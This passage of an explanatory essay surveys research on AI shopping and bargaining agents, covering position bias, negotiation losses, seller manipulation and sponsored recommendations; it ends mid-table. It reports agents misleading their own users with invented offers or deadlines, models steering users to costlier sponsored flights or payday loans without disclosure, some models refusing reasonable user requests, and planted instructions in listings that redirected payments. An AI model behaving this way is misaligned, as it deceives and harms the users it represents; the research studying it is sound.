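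Allouah and colleagues tested what agents would buy if they did all the shopping. They ran the shopping task 1,000 times in each category, changing only the order of the products. Some products took a large share of the purchases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its runs for fitness watches, compared with about 25% for the other two models. The agents never chose some other products, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

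This test probably overstates how concentrated real demand would be, because the agent received the same request every time, to buy for a typical person. A thousand real shoppers would make different requests. Still, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) gives reasons to expect agents' demand to be more uniform than people's. Language models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and the leading models learn from largely overlapping data with similar methods. The paper also notes that few researchers have studied how this affects demand across a whole market.

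A popular product can also lose its position when the model behind an agent is updated. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were working on their study, so they repeated the test with the same products, prices and descriptions. The most popular brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed. The Fitbit Versa lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 26. The final version also favoured products in the top row, which the Preview version had slightly disfavoured.

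When the researchers repeated their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 after almost two months, however, they found no significant drift in the agents' choices. The large shifts came with a new version, which a provider can introduce without sellers or users noticing.

### One agent and two million orders

Suppose two sellers, X and Y, offer equally good ink cartridges for $35 each. The shop always lists X first, and a popular agent picks the first of two equal products 55% of the time instead of 50%. No individual user loses anything.

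Now let the agent place two million such orders a month:

| | Orders for X | Orders for Y |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 55% for the first product | 1,100,000 | 900,000 |
| After an update that reverses the bias | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |

The bias moves 100,000 orders a month, worth $3.5 million, from Y to X. Chance alone could not do this, because if two million shoppers each tossed a coin, X's total would usually be within about 1,400 of one million. After the update, X loses 200,000 orders a month, or 18% of its sales, although it has done nothing differently.

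Users can lose money too. If X's place on the page lets it charge $1 more without losing orders, its customers together pay an extra $1.1 million a month. Hardly anyone would notice an extra dollar per order, let alone dispute it.

The effect depends on X always coming first. If the shop shuffled the two listings, the agent would still favour whichever came first, but neither seller would gain. A provider could also shuffle the products before the model reads them, but that would discard any useful information in the shop's ranking, such as which cartridges match the search best.

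Competition between agents offsets their biases only if those biases differ. The models in ACES preferred different columns, so a mixture of them would even out some of the differences between columns. It would not help products in the bottom row, because all three models favoured the top row.

### Descriptions written for AI buyers

Sellers can respond to these habits. In each category, Allouah and colleagues randomly picked one product that had sold at least once and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title. They gave the model the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the competitors' sales figures, and told it not to invent features. They then repeated the same 200 page arrangements with the new title.

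On average, the rewritten product gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buying agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and buying agent, but it was often large in the rest. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title put the size, the material and the words "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. With the same title, the desk pad gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and saw no significant change with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

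The desk pad itself had not changed, and neither had the rivals that lost sales to it. This outcome is not necessarily bad, because a clearer title can help a buyer, and rewriting a title falls well short of deliberate manipulation. However, only one seller in each category rewrote its title, and only once. If every seller did so, the gains might cancel out, and each would have to keep rewriting its title as AI models changed.

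Text elsewhere on the web can also influence agents. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) uses a test called FramingBench to examine how 19 persuasion techniques in comparison articles shift the product rankings of seven models. All seven were susceptible, including GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in the ACES experiments.

### Wider search and longer reasoning

ACES shows the agent all eight products at once. On a real site, an agent also has to decide which listings to open before choosing a product. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) studied both steps in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with data on how people shop.

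The agents searched more widely than people did. Both were less likely to open listings further down the ranking, but the effect was smaller for agents. The agents were also least likely to open listings in the middle, a pattern that people did not show and that researchers call "lost in the middle". A good cartridge halfway down the results might therefore do worse with an agent than one near the bottom.

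When the agents made their choice, position mattered mainly if they used little reasoning (the text a model writes before it answers). More reasoning also reduced the neglect of middle listings in every model that showed it. This helps to explain the strong position effects in ACES, because Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of the October version and switched off optional reasoning. They did so on the grounds that shoppers would not want to wait.

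The provider usually sets how much an agent reasons by default, and more reasoning takes longer and costs more. Two users of the same model could therefore get purchases of different quality because one has a cheaper plan, and neither would have an obvious way to tell.

### A comparison with human shoppers

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how agents and people choose between the same products. The researchers' software, ABxLab, intercepts a web page and edits it before the agent sees it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put one product in the basket. In some trials, one of the pages has an extra line of text, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter has made the product a top pick. The researchers tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. They also asked 30 people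 to make 50 choices each between the same pairs of products.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for five of the models and for people. Negative numbers in the first column mean that the agent preferred the product it viewed second.

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra line of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
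| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
| o4 Mini | 11 | 81 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

GPT-4.1 Nano mostly bought the first product it saw. Most other models relied heavily on ratings, and many of them switched to price when the two products had equal ratings. Llama 4 Maverick then favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. When ratings and prices were both equal, the extra text often determined the choice, and its effect on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53.

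Two models that reason before they answer, GPT-5 and o3, showed no significant order effect when ratings were equal, which fits the findings of Wadi and Ma. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, favoured the second product by 47 points when ratings and prices were both equal. The extra text still influenced GPT-5 and o3 despite their reasoning.

Some of these responses are sensible. Many users would want an agent to choose the cheaper of two equally rated products, and one of the extra lines offered a second product free. An expert recommendation is also useful if it is true, but the agents had no evidence for it beyond the page itself.

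The agents also took users' remarks very literally. When the instructions included a note that the user did not trust expert recommendations, claims of expert approval lost nearly all their effect. When the note was that the user highly valued them, the agents followed them almost every time, largely ignoring price and rating. Someone who mentions being "on a tight budget" may therefore get the cheaper product even if a much better one costs only slightly more.

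### Whether people do any better

Human shoppers are biased too. They look at the top of the page first and respond to badges, and sellers have exploited both habits for years. An imperfect agent could still choose better than its user.

The comparison by Cherep and colleagues seems to count against this reply, because their human participants were less sensitive than every model. Averaged over the four features, the effect was about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. But a small effect doesn't show good judgement, since a participant who clicked at random would show no bias on this measure, and neither would a group whose members had strong but opposite tastes. There were only 30 participants, and only the extra text had a statistically significant effect on them. Cherep and colleagues also cite experiments with other products in which people's preference for the first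 of two items was around 30%.

Other comparisons favour the agents. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, a low rank deterred agents less than it deters people. In ACES, agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are to the prices of individual brands. An agent can also consider products from more than one shop. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an economic model of shopping with AI, treats this as a basic difference from shoppers without AI, who are assumed to compare only the products on one platform. The model does not measure this advantage, but it is plausible. A user who would have opened three listings may well get a better cartridge from an agent that reads thirty, even if the agent favours the top row.

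The reply is less convincing for the market as a whole. People share some biases, such as favouring products near the top of the page, so their mistakes don't fully cancel out either. But they differ in taste and in how carefully they read, and their habits change slowly, so a seller can expect them to read the page next month much as they do now. If a seller's customers all use one agent, the seller can lose a quarter of the market when the agent's provider installs a new version.

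## How agents bargain over price

In the shopping tests described so far, each product had a fixed price. But many prices are negotiable, such as those of used cars and second-hand furniture, and some agents already negotiate them. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) mention an agent from Pine AI, where Li works, that negotiates bills by telephone. Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

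A bargaining agent can buy the right product but pay more than necessary. In experiments, the size of the loss depends heavily on which model the agent uses, and the people who lost money do not seem to have noticed.

### A test with a secret cost and a fixed budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over cars, electronics and property. The researchers collected 100 real products with their retail prices and asked GPT-4o to estimate the wholesale cost of each. Both agents see the retail price, but only the seller's agent sees the wholesale cost, and it must not sell for less. The buyer's agent must stay within a budget and is told to get the lowest price it can.

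The buyer's and seller's agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, starting with the buyer's. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the current price and classified the buyer's agent as having accepted, walked away or continued negotiating. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself. Across 50 of the products and five budget levels, this produced 20,250 negotiations.

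The table shows the five budgets for one of the products, a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596.

| Budget level | Budget for the Camry | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
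| Wholesale cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 20% below wholesale | $17,277 | None |

At the lowest budget, the only correct result is no deal. Two measures describe how well the buyer's agent did:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

out-of-budget rate = negotiations in which the buyer accepts a price above its budget / all negotiations

If the Camry sells for $25,000, the price reduction rate is 7.4%. The out-of-budget rate is a share of all negotiations, including those that end without a deal, so an agent that rarely closes a deal will rarely overspend. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest out-of-budget rate of the nine models, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level.

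### Four ways to bargain badly

Some buyers' agents went over budget. The out-of-budget rate ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. No model overspent at the two highest of the five budget levels, which implies that Qwen2.5-7B overspent almost 20% of the time at the other three. Sellers' agents sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of negotiations. Zhu and colleagues blame weak numerical reasoning and a failure to follow instructions. The budget was set only in the agent's instructions, and a cap in the payment system would have blocked the over-budget purchases.

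Such a cap would not prevent agents from paying more than the retail price, which they did mostly when the budget was 20% above retail. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller's agent often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent disclosed the budget, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller's agent then asked for a price close to that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted because the price was within budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this mistake. A fixed rule against paying more than the retail price would have protected users of the other four models.

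Some buyers' agents also kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit. Weaker models with low budgets did this most, often when they should have walked away. This wastes time and computing power, but the user keeps their money.

Finally, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's offer once it was within budget instead of pushing for a lower price. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and the largest and smallest averages were nearly nine percentage points apart. Part of that gap would exist however the agents bargained, because a buyer with $24,296 to spend on the Camry can only close a deal at a discount of 10% or more. But the pattern fits Shimizu and colleagues' finding that models hardly distinguish between prices below the limit. A user who sets a high limit so that the purchase won't fail may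 well pay more as a result.

### What a weaker agent costs

To measure how much money a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price.

| Weaker model | As buyer against DeepSeek-R1 | As seller against DeepSeek-R1 |
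|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pays about 2% more | Receives 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pays about 2% more | Receives 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pays 1.1% more | Receives 6.9% less |

The sellers' losses are percentages of the price, so their profits fell by a much larger percentage. At the discounts in this comparison, a seller of the Camry would make about $3,750 over wholesale with DeepSeek-R1 and about $715 with GPT-3.5. However, the average payment was over $1.4 million, so property sales largely determine these percentages, and they are a poor guide to how much a headphone buyer would lose by using a weak agent.

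The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in the full set of negotiations too. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyer models got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, compared with a 14.9-point difference between the toughest and softest seller models when the buyer was GPT-3.5. Businesses therefore have more to gain from a better model than consumers do, and will probably buy one sooner.

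### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all nine models. Studies from 2026 test newer models but use different bargaining games, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The most encouraging result is that more capable models were better at keeping to limits, such as not making a loss. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which agents for a buying firm and a supplier agreed on a quantity and a payment. Models in the least capable of three tiers accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top one. However, the prompts included the profit formulas, which a shopper's instructions would not. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found that leading models sold below cost in up to 38.3% of episodes, while a much smaller model trained for the task never did. A simple check of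 each deal against the agent's limit therefore still makes sense.

Agents may accept bad deals partly because of how developers train them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) argues that training rewards fluency and agreeableness, whereas bargaining requires holding to a price under pressure. The researchers ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. The buyer that conceded most readily got the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals. The most successful model opened far from its limit, then conceded in measured steps.

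The gaps between models also persist in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run an online business for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so the number of deals would not have shown which models bargained well.

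More information does not necessarily help an agent bargain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. If the buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept $1, they have $1 of gains to divide. Buyers that knew the seller's limit got only 32% to 37% of the gains, although economic theory predicts that an agent with this knowledge will take most of them. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, buyers got 58% to 70%.

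This happened because agents that did not know the other side's limit opened with a demand beyond it in about two thirds of trials, while informed agents opened with smaller demands and conceded more. Informed agents also tended to mislead the other side about their own limits, but this did not get them better prices. A car buyer who tells their agent what the dealer paid might therefore get a worse deal, unless the agent also has instructions about how to use the figure.

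### Project Deal

Project Deal, the office market that produced the duplicate snowboard, tested how agents of unequal ability traded goods that people owned and wanted to sell. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and ran four markets in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model.

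Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them. The participants did not know which market counted, or that some of them had had a weaker agent, until they completed a survey.

Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Both differences are statistically significant, and each is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

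The participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages could hide a disadvantage to Haiku users, because their overpriced purchases and underpriced sales would cancel out. But the other survey answers also showed no clear difference between the models. Satisfaction with individual deals was only slightly higher for Opus, and the difference was not significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily arise by chance, though with so few people a real preference could also go undetected.

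Telling the agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which chance could explain. Buyers who wanted their agents to be aggressive did not pay less.

Instructions about delay may matter a great deal. In the experiments by Liang and Xu, each agent's prompt stated how much each side would lose from delay. Those settings accounted for 90% of the explainable variation in how the gains were split. An agent told to be patient may get a better price than one told to be tough. In a consumer product, the provider is more likely than the user to write such a setting.

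Project Deal has clear limits. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading mostly cheap items with colleagues, and no business was trying to profit from them. Agents chose which deals to pursue, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better deals. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has an interest in the result. Zhu and colleagues, however, found the same pattern with other companies' models.

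However, a more capable agent does not always get a better deal. Liang and Xu found that capability helped among OpenAI's models, where replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. When selling to other companies' top models, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the gains, while Alibaba's equally advanced Qwen kept only 27%.

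*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists certification as one remedy, so that each agent deals only with others of similar ability, but a certificate based on general capability would have treated Gemini and Qwen as equals. Another remedy, a baseline service for everyone, does not depend on ranking agents by ability. The paper also points out that agents could protect consumers from the power online platforms now hold over them, so a market with unequal agents is not necessarily worse than the present one.

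### Staying on the buyer's side

A bargaining agent sometimes starts to talk like the party it is bargaining with. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between customers' and sellers' agents over cars, hotel rooms and business supplies. In one, a customer's agent booking a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

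Depending on the model, this drift occurred in 5% to 70% of the sales conversations, usually in the customer's agent. It began after seven or eight turns on average. Models that reason before they answer drifted almost as often as those that don't (33% against 38%). Telling agents that they represented only the customer did not solve the problem. Making agents state their role in every message reduced drift to about 9% in the models tested this way. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5, one of the newest, drifted least.

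Drift rarely stops a sale. About 93% of the conversations ended in a transaction, and the researchers looked for drift only in those. A provider that judges its agent by completed purchases would count every case of drift they found as a success.

In 2026, Li and Shi tested whether 13 models could follow a user's private instructions while a counterparty tried to get around them. In one example, a used-car seller tells the agent not to reveal that the minimum price is $12,000, the buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent names it. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they were so cautious that they refused reasonable requests from their own user. The methods that Li and Shi tried reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. On a new set of tasks, even the better group of models revealed something they should have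 withheld about 18% of the time.

An agent can also reveal how much its user would pay by asking the questions that a person like its user would ask. Alavi and Nozari (2026) call this role coherence in *When Agents Shop for You*.

In one experiment, an agent shopped for headphones on behalf of six invented consumers, whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. In one condition, the agent got only a description of the consumer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget, without the maximum price. In the other, it got the maximum price and strict instructions to keep it secret. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the most that the buyer would pay.

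| Buyer's maximum | Average estimate, agent given a description | Average estimate, agent given a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Across all six consumers, each extra dollar in the buyer's maximum raised the estimate by $1.00 when the agent had a description, but by only 21 cents when it had a secret number. Removing every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations only reduced the $1.00 increase to 93 cents. The student's agent deliberated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's agent asked about lossless sound and didn't object to $399.99.

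Alavi and Nozari argue that instructing the agent to protect the user's privacy cannot fix this, because the agent is not disobeying any instruction. They suggest changing what the agent receives, for example by having an intermediary turn the description into a generic request. That would make the shopping less personal.

The experiment used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for every role, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. The seller's agent also never used the estimates to raise a price. Still, the result suggests that a user who expects to haggle should give the agent a price limit and little personal background. The seller may still be able to work out the limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists ways in which an agent's concessions reveal it, including their size, their timing and how they shrink as the agent approaches its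 limit. The headphone conversations lasted at most four turns, and a longer negotiation would give the seller more information.

### Why these losses are hard to complain about

Bad bargaining is harder for a user to detect than an order that exceeds the budget or the list price, because the user would have to know what a better agent would have paid. The participants in Project Deal had more to compare than an ordinary shopper does, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. They still rated the weaker model's deals and the stronger model's as equally fair.

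*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents bargaining alone with agents that could consult a simulated user, in 11,200 runs with eight models. An active user raised their side's payout by 13.7% on average, but by only 1.4% in the used-car game. A conversation with the user at the start accounted for about half of the average gain. Users who only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

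But in 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled or pressured that user. Some agents misreported the other side's offer, claimed to have sent a counteroffer they had not sent, or invented a deadline. Users could not check these claims because they could not see the messages between the two agents. This behavior was unrelated to the payout, so a good price is not evidence that the agent reported honestly. It also makes asking users to confirm a deal a weaker safeguard, since they may approve it because of something the agent made up.

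Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer cartridge for no more than $60. The agent negotiates a price of $58, but a better agent would have got it for $55. The cartridge fits, the price is within the limit and the seller has done nothing wrong. The user has lost only $3, and to complain would have to show that $55 was achievable in a negotiation that never took place. A single case would also prove little, because the same agent may bargain better or worse on another day.

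The pattern shows up only across many negotiations. Anthropic found the gap between Opus and Haiku only because it ran the same market four times. The provider is usually the only party with records of many negotiations from the buyers' side. It could rerun a sample with a stronger model and tell its users how much more they are paying with their current one.

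## How sellers and providers steer an agent

A bargaining agent can lose its user money without anyone tampering with it. In other cases, someone deliberately tries to change what the agent chooses. A seller may learn how agents choose and adapt, for example by answering faster than its rivals. A fraudster may lie to the agent, as in version C of the ink example, where a false listing sells counterfeit ink. The provider may also earn more from some products than from others, which leads the user in version D to pay $58 for ink that costs $35 elsewhere.

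The remedies also differ. A seller that gains an advantage by responding quickly has done nothing wrong, and the provider can fix the problem by changing how its agent collects offers. Fraud calls for checks on sellers' claims. Neither remedy helps when the provider itself steers the agent, because the provider writes the agent's instructions.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues from Microsoft and Arizona State University studied sellers' influence in a simulated market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. They invented 100 customers and 300 businesses, each business either a Mexican restaurant or a home-improvement contractor. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent has no information on which restaurants offer all of this,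 and the restaurants' agents have none on what the customer wants or can spend.

The agents can take five actions. A customer's agent can search for businesses and send a payment. A business's agent can send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. Agents on both sides can send text messages and fetch the messages sent to them.

The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer:

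utility = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, V is $22, and a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, they lose the whole $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases. The measure is harsh, since most diners would still get some value from a meal without live music.

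When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse with a keyword search that returned pages of ten results, but the leading companies' models still beat a strategy that, without knowing restaurants' amenities, bought from the cheapest one serving the right dish.

Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's shorter account of the same experiments. An agent that can read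 more listings than a person therefore won't necessarily make a better purchase.

### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists do harm partly because agents contact unsuitable businesses, receive their offers early and accept one. In a separate test that supports this, the researchers recorded whether each agent accepted the first, second or third offer to arrive.

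| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that this first-proposal bias gives speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. That range is rough. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each model may have made as few as 15 purchases, and GPT-4.1 favoured the first contractor's offer over the third by a factor of only 4.5. If the three offers were equally good, choosing the first left the customer no worse off.

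An agent that pays as soon as it receives an acceptable offer misses any better one that arrives later. If one ink seller immediately offers $58 and another offers $35 ten seconds later, the agent will already have paid the first seller. Sellers would then gain more from replying faster than from lowering their prices.

The provider could probably fix this without a better model. When the leading models saw three identical businesses together in a list of search results, they chose almost evenly among them. Software around the agent could therefore hold all offers until a deadline and show them to the model together. The agent might still favour certain positions, as agents did in the mock-shop experiments, but a slow seller's offer would at least be considered.

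### False claims and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, invented happy customers or spread scare stories about rivals. Others planted instructions that looked like commands from whoever runs the agent. These can work because a language model receives the seller's description and its own instructions as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to follow.

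| Model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the most aggressive kind |
| GPT-4o | More payments to cheats | Often sent every payment to cheats |
| GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments to cheats, especially after false awards and popularity claims | Often sent every payment to cheats |

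An agent that resists all of this could still buy the counterfeit ink in version C. It can disregard a fake award because the user never asked for an award-winning cartridge, but it has to consider a claim that the cartridge is genuine because it is looking for a genuine one. The false claim reads exactly like a true one. To detect it, the agent needs evidence from outside the listing, such as the manufacturer's list of authorised sellers.

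These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, *The Illusion of Choice* tested an assistant that looks up sources before it answers. The researchers poisoned some of the sources and also instructed the assistant to slant what it found. The share of correct decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points among people who relied on the assistant and by up to 28 points among AI agents that did. Because the test combined both manipulations, it doesn't show how much harm an outsider could do by poisoning sources alone.

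### How providers earn money and what they promise

A provider can earn money from a user's choice through advertising, commissions or sales of its own-brand products. A provider that charges sellers a fee, as OpenAI did with Instant Checkout, earns nothing when its agent sends a user to a cheaper shop that doesn't pay the fee. Experiments so far have mostly studied sponsors, so there is less evidence about own brands.

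OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Users on the Free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. BestMediaInfo reported that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads. By August, OpenAI had extended ads to 31 European markets, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026).

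Microsoft also places ads below the answers in its Copilot assistant. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of the field, found no publicly documented system that openly auctions space inside the generated answer.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, and an audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that the company does so. Its promise that advertisers don't influence the answers is much harder to check, because nobody outside the company knows what ChatGPT would have recommended without them. Keeping ads separate also requires a page that the user sees, and an agent that buys on its own within limits doesn't show one.

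Advertising can also reach an agent through its tools, sometimes without the provider's involvement. Many agents call outside services, such as product searches, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that use it and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and almost two thirds of the links hid their destination. Any label goes to the model, so the user may not see it. The researchers could not test servers that require a login, so advertising may be more common than they found.

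### Sponsored recommendations in experiments

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. Each of 23 models acted as the assistant of a flight-booking site. Its instructions suggested but did not require that it favour airlines that paid the site a commission. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

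In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, but most models often brought up a sponsored flight. The experiment also tested whether the model described that flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, and whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Praised the sponsored flight above the requested one | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
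|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

A model that rarely promotes a sponsored option may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely praised the sponsored flight above the other, and it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsors strongly but disclosed them more than half the time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights from any model, so fact-checking an assistant's answer would not have revealed the bias.

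The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the models were following instructions, and that the experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or any other deployed assistant steers its users. That is right, but the experiment does show how little a provider would have to do to steer them, since one mild suggestion was enough for most models. Obedience doesn't fully explain the results, though. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer's interests, it often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

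*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, including two released in 2026. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time according to one AI judge, and 71% according to another that scored the same answers.

The user's wealth mattered far more than the site's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the models they tested, though a few, such as Claude Opus 4.5, treated rich and poor users almost alike. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so the higher fare did not reliably buy a better airline, which the blog suggests richer travellers may prefer.

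In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time.

### Why users do not notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant steers them. In the experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They then asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each participant's detection score was the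 share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
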